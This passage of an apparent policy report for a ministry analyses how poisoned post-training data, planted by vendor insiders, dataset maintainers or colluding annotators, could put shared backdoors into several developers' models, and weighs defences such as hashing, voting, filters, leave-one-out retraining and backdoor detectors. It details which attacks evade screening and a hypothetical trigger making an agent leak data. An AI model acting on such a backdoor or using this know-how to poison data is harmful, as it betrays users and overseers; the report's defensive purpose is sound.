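Of these, the backdoor in agent traces comes closest to completing the chain. It needed few examples, got past most of the screening that Boisvert and colleagues tried, and worked in both Qwen and Llama. In another test, they trained heavily poisoned models on up to 5,000 clean customer-service and tool-use examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. This kind of tampering also suits the products vendors resell.

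The evidence still has gaps. In that last test, half of the original training data was poisoned, far more than a vendor's customer would likely take in. One screening model also caught 69% of the traces in which a tampered web page had misled the teacher, although 372 of the 1,242 would have remained. Training agents specifically not to leak data might also remove the backdoor.

It seems plausible that one compromise would reach two developers through a resold environment or a widely used public dataset, but unlikely through a custom labelling project. An attack that produces the same wrong answer in three leading models is considerably less likely, but the ministry should still treat it as possible, because three separate brand names do not rule it out.

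### Ranking the levels of access

The chain ranks possible compromises by how many developers a single change could reach. This order differs from the one an attacker would use to damage a single model, where one rented account may be the cheapest way into the developer's data.

| Rank | Access | Why it could reach several developers | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor's staff or systems | Can alter a standard product after reviewers approve it | Most of the vendor's work may be bespoke |
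| 2 | Maintainer of a public dataset or tool | Everyone who installs or downloads the new copy gets the change | Outsiders can inspect it, and developers may use older copies |
| 3 | Group of annotator accounts | Can outvote honest annotators, possibly in several projects | Has to pass each project's checks separately |
| 4 | One annotator account | Only if the vendor or client reuses the work | The work usually goes to one client |

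Whether a vendor insider or the maintainer of a public dataset ranks first depends on which models the ministry uses. If it compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the insider is the greater concern, because those developers reportedly share two vendors but say little about their use of public data. If it uses open-weight models, the maintainer should probably come first, because developers of those models often name the public datasets they use. A maintainer also doesn't have to get past a vendor's review, and later datasets may copy the altered records.

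A malicious tool could reach more companies than a dataset could, but an attacker who used the tool only to steal credentials, as in the LiteLLM case, would still have to change training data or code at each company. If the stolen credentials gave access to a vendor's systems, the attack would belong in the top row of the table.

A group of accounts ranks well below a vendor insider because its members usually have to repeat their work for each client. Such a group could be more dangerous if one vendor assigned the same people to several developers' projects. The attacks would then share a cause and perhaps a trigger, but the files would differ, so searching the second developer's data for copied records would not reveal the connection.

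## Reducing shared exposure, for vendors, developers and buyers

Vendors, developers and buyers can each help reduce shared exposure. A vendor knows who did the work, a developer can retrain a model and see what changes, and a buyer such as the ministry can choose which models to compare and how much to rely on their agreement. Many of the usual defences catch careless work better than sabotage.

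### What vendors can check

A vendor that checks identities only at sign-up learns who opened an account, but not who is using it a month later. Repeating the check at random moments during paid work would catch some rented accounts, but not when the owner is on hand to appear on camera. Repeated checks also mean collecting more identity material, which Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen from Mercor.

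Vendors can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. Someone who guesses at random between two answers has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so these questions are good at catching people who aren't trying. Making one question in 20 a test question takes about 5% of the labelling budget. But a saboteur who judges honestly except when a prompt contains the trigger will get all ten right. To catch them, the vendor would have to put the trigger in a test question, and it doesn't know what the trigger is.

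Having several people label each item is a better defence, provided that the vendor decides who labels what. Suppose a project has 100,000 items, three labels per item and 500 annotators, of whom ten (2%) are colluding. If the vendor assigns annotators at random, the colluders hold at least two of the three votes with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

They make 6,000 of the 300,000 judgements but decide only 118 items, about 0.12% of the total. Random assignment limits their influence because it places most of their votes on items that only one of them judges.

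If annotators can choose their own tasks, the colluders can put exactly two votes on each item they target, so their 6,000 judgements decide 3,000 items, about 25 times as many. An ordinary qualification rule can also help them. Suppose 10,000 of the items are about chemistry, only 50 annotators may label them, and all ten colluders have qualified. The colluders make up 20% of that group and decide about 10% of its items, even though the vendor assigns those items at random.

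| How items reach annotators | Items the colluders decide |
|---|---|
| At random, from all 500 annotators | 118 |
| At random, within the chemistry group | 1,040 |
| Colluders choose their items | 3,000 |

A vendor can look for collusion by counting the items that two accounts have both labelled. With 600 judgements each, two annotators assigned at random would share about four items. Colluders who chose their items and always worked in the same pairs would share 600, or about 67 per pair if they rotated partners evenly. In the chemistry group, however, any two annotators would share about 36 items, so the count would not help identify colluders. The vendor would have to check which pairs of accounts repeatedly outvote the third annotator, but honest annotators with similar tastes also do this.

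Paying for five labels instead of three raises the labelling cost by two-thirds. In the chemistry group, it would cut the share of items the colluders decide from 10.4% to 5.8%. It wouldn't help if annotators choose their tasks and the colluders still do 2% of the work, because the extra labels would give them more votes to place.

Voting works for rankings, but example answers and training environments need a reviewer who reads or runs them. Reviewers miss many problems even when nobody is trying to deceive them. 硅星人Pro reports that a check of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, found substantial problems in 59.4% of them.

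A vendor's own staff can still edit a dataset after review. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations cryptographically sign the original data, have each person who changes it sign the revision, and log changes in a record that nobody can rewrite. A vendor that did this could show a customer what had changed since approval and who had changed it. The signatures don't show whether the data was sound when it was first signed, and an insider who controls the signing keys can sign a bad change.

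### What developers can do with the data

The easiest measure is to fix each dataset to one version and check its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one character is altered. The publisher posts the hash, and the downloader checks that their copy produces the same one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes this check in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. A developer that does this won't pick up a tampered update, but it will also miss genuine corrections. The check doesn't help if someone altered the file before the publisher computed the hash.

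Hashes also stop matching once a developer rewrites the data it bought. According to 硅星人Pro, a lab may turn 100,000 purchased records into 300,000 by varying their form. If the vendor later reports a bad batch, the lab can find the altered copies only if it recorded which original each copy came from.

A developer can check whether datasets share sources before mixing them. Li and colleagues advise choosing datasets that don't overlap, and removing duplicates where overlap is unavoidable. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, draws on both OpenR1-Math-220k and a larger collection that already contains it, and 5.3% of its records are unintended duplicates. Of the 83 datasets Li and colleagues started from, 17 had a duplicate rate above 1%. Removing duplicates stops a tampered record from counting twice but still leaves one copy. Checking sources is more useful after one turns out to be bad, because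 developers can then identify the mixtures that contain it, as far as the datasets' makers documented their sources.

Developers can also screen the records themselves, but this has worked poorly against careful tampering. Chaudhari and colleagues tested two filters on 100 of their altered reasoning traces and 100 clean ones. The first used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A threshold that removed 15% of the altered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than removing traces at random.

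The second filter used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace for consistency. With a threshold that discarded only 2% of clean traces, it caught 4% of the altered ones. With a stricter threshold that discarded 14% of clean traces, it caught 41% of the altered traces where the planted text was simply added to the reasoning, but only 18% of those where a model had blended it in. At the stricter threshold, a developer screening 990 clean traces and ten blended ones would discard about 139 clean traces to remove about two blended ones.

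#### Limiting and testing each supplier

A developer could cap the share of training data that comes from any one vendor. This would help against a general bias, such as the one *Phantom Transfer* spread through ordinary answers, because that effect depended on the share of poisoned data. A cap would do little against a backdoor with a trigger, which can need only about 100 altered examples. To keep every vendor below 100 examples in a dataset of one million, a developer would need more than 10,000 vendors.

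Developers can also retrain the model without one supplier's data and compare the two versions. If only the version trained with that supplier's data recommends a certain accounting package, the data deserves a closer look. Labs already run such tests to find out whether a purchase was worth the money, and 硅星人Pro reports that some have blacklisted vendors whose data proved to be a mess.

This test can miss a backdoor in two ways. The models trained with and without a vendor's data will answer alike unless the test prompts happen to contain the backdoor's trigger. And if two vendors resold the same tampered environment, leaving out either one would still leave the other's copy in the training data. Leaving out both vendors would remove both copies, but with ten vendors, testing every pair takes 45 extra training runs, on top of the ten needed to leave out each vendor alone. A developer could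 save money by running the tests on small models, but might miss something that only a larger model learns.

#### Training that tolerates bad labels

Some versions of preference training allow for wrong labels. Robust DPO, for example, assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability ε and corrects the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

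If mistakes are random, this gives the same result on average as training on correct labels. But suppose an attacker flips the label on every prompt that contains the trigger, 1,000 labels out of 100,000. The overall error rate is 1%, so the developer sets ε to 0.01, and the formula gives the recorded label a weight of about 1.01 and the reversed one about −0.01. The correction therefore hardly changes what the model learns from the triggered prompts.

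*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which existing defences gave only limited protection against flipped labels. It also shows that an attacker can often get the same result with fewer flips than earlier attacks used, so a developer shouldn't treat the thresholds in published experiments as safe limits. The paper also gives theoretical bounds on how far a given number of untrusted labels could move a reward model, which a developer might use to decide how many labels to accept from one person.

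A certificate is a proof that no attack with a given number of flipped preference labels can succeed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives some for DPO, but only for a simplified kind of model whose preferences depend on a fixed list of features. Nobody can yet produce one for a full language model.

#### Searching the finished model

The last chance to find a backdoor is in the model itself. NIST describes two approaches as proposed rather than established: looking for backdoor features in the model's internal workings, and watching for triggers while the model is in use.

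Detection has worked well in tests where researchers planted the problem themselves. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple detectors on the internal activity of their sleeper-agent models. The detectors scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the researchers warned that backdoors planted on purpose might be unusually easy to detect. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Most buyers can also only send prompts, so the ministry shouldn't expect to find a backdoor by testing a closed model itself.

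A developer that finds a backdoor could give its competitors the trigger and the hashes of the bad records, as security companies exchange descriptions of malware. This would take little effort and would help most where the developers share a supplier.

### More vendors or fewer?

A developer that adds vendors gives attackers more ways in. Whether it also reduces the risk of joint failure depends on which vendors its competitors use. The table covers three developers and treats vendors as independent. It uses the previous section's illustrative figures of a 5% chance that an attacker gets altered data through a given vendor and a 30% chance that the data then changes a given customer's model.

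| Vendors | A given developer is affected | At least two of three are affected |
|---|---|---|
| One, serving all three developers | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| One per developer, none shared | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| Three, each serving all three developers | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Three per developer, none shared | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The client lists suggest a market most like the third row. Three developers that all spread their purchases over the same few vendors are about three times as likely to suffer a joint compromise as three that share only one vendor, even though each may believe it has diversified. The table assumes that a vendor supplying a third of the data is as dangerous as one supplying all of it, which is roughly right for triggered backdoors but overstates the risk from general biases.

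Separate vendors would be much safer for the ministry, but developers have little reason to arrange this because the risk to a single developer is the same in the first two rows. A developer that pays extra for an exclusive environment does so to stay ahead of competitors, and any gain in independence is a side effect. Changing vendors is also expensive. Dagher cites Epoch AI, which interviewed 18 practitioners and concluded that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while scaling, more than finding experts.

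Labelling data in-house removes the shared vendor. Moonshot rarely buys data from outside, according to a vendor who spoke to 硅星人Pro. The same article says that nine in ten DeepSeek researchers reportedly work on data, and that teams at large labs may label data while they wait for computing time. If that is accurate, a saboteur would have to get a job at each company. In-house staff can still be saboteurs, as ByteDance's intern showed, and a company with its own annotators may still use public datasets or another developer's model as a teacher. It also has to find its own lawyers, doctors and chemists, a job that vendors had taken over.

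#### What separate data can guarantee

Cohen and colleagues work out how much protection extra models can give when all of them are trained on the same dataset. That protection depends on whether the errors come from the data or from chance events during training.

If a group makes up one in 10,000 people, a dataset of 10,000 random records has about a 37% chance of including nobody from it. With three times as much data the chance is 5%, and with seven times as much it is 0.09%. Cohen and colleagues prove that every learning method needs the extra data in cases like this.

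For errors that come from chance events, they can guarantee that retraining on the same data helps, under one condition. For a fixed set of random choices, the method must usually make the same prediction whichever sample it trained on. Let *q* be the chance that one model errs on a case, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different predictions. Then, provided *q* is below one half, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

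P(all *k* models err) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Three models trained on separate datasets would all err with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Methods that meet the condition also need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate data when there are only a few models. They write that, for hard cases, running several models gives "false security" unless independent data streams support them.

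The theorems cover yes-or-no classifiers and random samples, not language models or tampering. Under the theorems, two random halves of one large dataset are independent. But if an attacker had planted 500 examples in that dataset, each half would contain about 250, which could be enough to affect the models trained on both halves. Protection against tampering requires data from different sources, with different people able to change each one.

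### What official guidance and proposed rules ask for

According to NIST's taxonomy, poisoning can enter during post-training through instruction tuning and RLHF, which may draw on many human contributors, and finding poisoned items in a large corpus may be very difficult. A NIST bulletin describes the guidelines as voluntary.

The NSA, CISA and FBI guidance is more specific, recommending that organisations sign the datasets used in fine-tuning, alignment and RLHF. It also advises them to consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. This is also only advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The certificate is weak because it covers only known compromised data, so a provider that has never looked for tampering can sign it honestly.

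California and the European Union both have binding disclosure rules that cover this data. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to train their systems, including for fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content, and the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

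The EU template is more helpful on teacher models than on vendors or datasets. A developer must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data. It must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that kind of content. If a developer used a trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A preference dataset of 100,000 items with 1,000 tokens each has only 100 million, so the developer could leave it out, even though a dataset that size is large enough to carry a backdoor. For private datasets that aren't publicly known, a general description is enough, so the EU summary needn't mention Mercor or Surge.

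American proposals on data vendors aim to slow Chinese AI development, not to prevent joint failures. King reported that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between US government contracts and work for companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. That choice might be easy for Mercor if China provided only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, as 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) also reported.

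Dagher proposes a broader rule. Since 2025, the Justice Department has restricted bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rules exclude data that doesn't relate to individuals, and so exclude most training data. Under Dagher's plan, a new executive order would extend them to training data and environments made for a customer. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owns the customer and what the data will train.

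Such a rule could make Chinese models a somewhat more independent check on American ones, because they would no longer share American vendors. Dagher also reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting exports of their own training data. But his proposal exempts public datasets, and Chinese developers that lost access to vendors might rely more on distilling American models, which would make Chinese and American models more alike. The customer checks might be the most useful part for the ministry's purpose, because they would give regulators a record of which developers buy from which vendor, though Dagher doesn't propose publishing it.

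### What buyers can ask

Disclosure rules leave so much out that the ministry has to ask developers directly. It should ask about the exact model it uses, since a developer's suppliers can change from one release to the next.

| Question for each developer | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Which companies supplied labels, written examples or training environments? | Names, dates, and whether other developers could buy the same product |
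| Which public datasets did you use in post-training? | Exact versions and hashes |
| Which models wrote, ranked or filtered your training data? | All teacher models, judges and reward models |
| Which outside tools did you use for training and grading? | Versions, and how you check updates |

The ministry also needs to know how each developer tested what it received, including which suppliers it has tried leaving out and what its filters missed in trials with planted examples. Details of a failed test are useful partly because they show that the developer ran one.

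Joint failure is about pairs of developers, so the ministry should score each pair, once for each row of the table:

- 0: an independent auditor compared both developers' records and found no overlap.
- 1: both developers gave full answers and the answers don't overlap, but nobody has checked them.
- 2: they share a supplier but say that they received separate products.
- 3: they share a product, dataset, model or tool, or at least one of them refused to answer.

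The pair's overall score should be the highest of its four scores, because an attacker needs only one shared channel. Suppose two developers use different vendors, teachers and tools but both trained on UltraFeedback. They score 3 for datasets and 1 for each of the other channels. Averaging these to 1.5 would obscure the risk that one altered copy of UltraFeedback could reach both. When two models with a score of 3 agree on something an outsider might want to influence, the ministry should count that as one opinion instead of two, although the score doesn't imply that anyone has tampered with anything.

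Many developers will refuse to answer because their supplier lists would show competitors what they are working on. An auditor bound to secrecy could compare two developers' lists and report only the scores. The auditor could also compare hashes of individual records, which would find exact copies but miss reworded ones. Several governments asking for this together would have more influence than one ministry. A contract could also require developers to report any breach at a supplier, so that the ministry doesn't learn of another breach like Mercor's from the press.

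If a developer still refuses, the ministry should give the pair a 3 and decide how much to rely on its agreement without the missing information. It could also swap in a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Olmo learned partly from Qwen and GPT-4.1, so it isn't independent of every other model, but the ministry can see the overlap and plan around it. Olmo may also make more mistakes than the leading closed models.

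When a shared error in a decision would do serious harm, at least one check should not involve a language model. An official can read the original document, or an ordinary program can redo the calculation. The ministry can also follow NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components and limit what their outputs can do. For example, an agent that reads grant applications doesn't need to send messages outside the ministry. If it is unable to send them, a trigger hidden in an application can't make it email confidential data to the applicant, even if all three developers' models contain the same backdoor.
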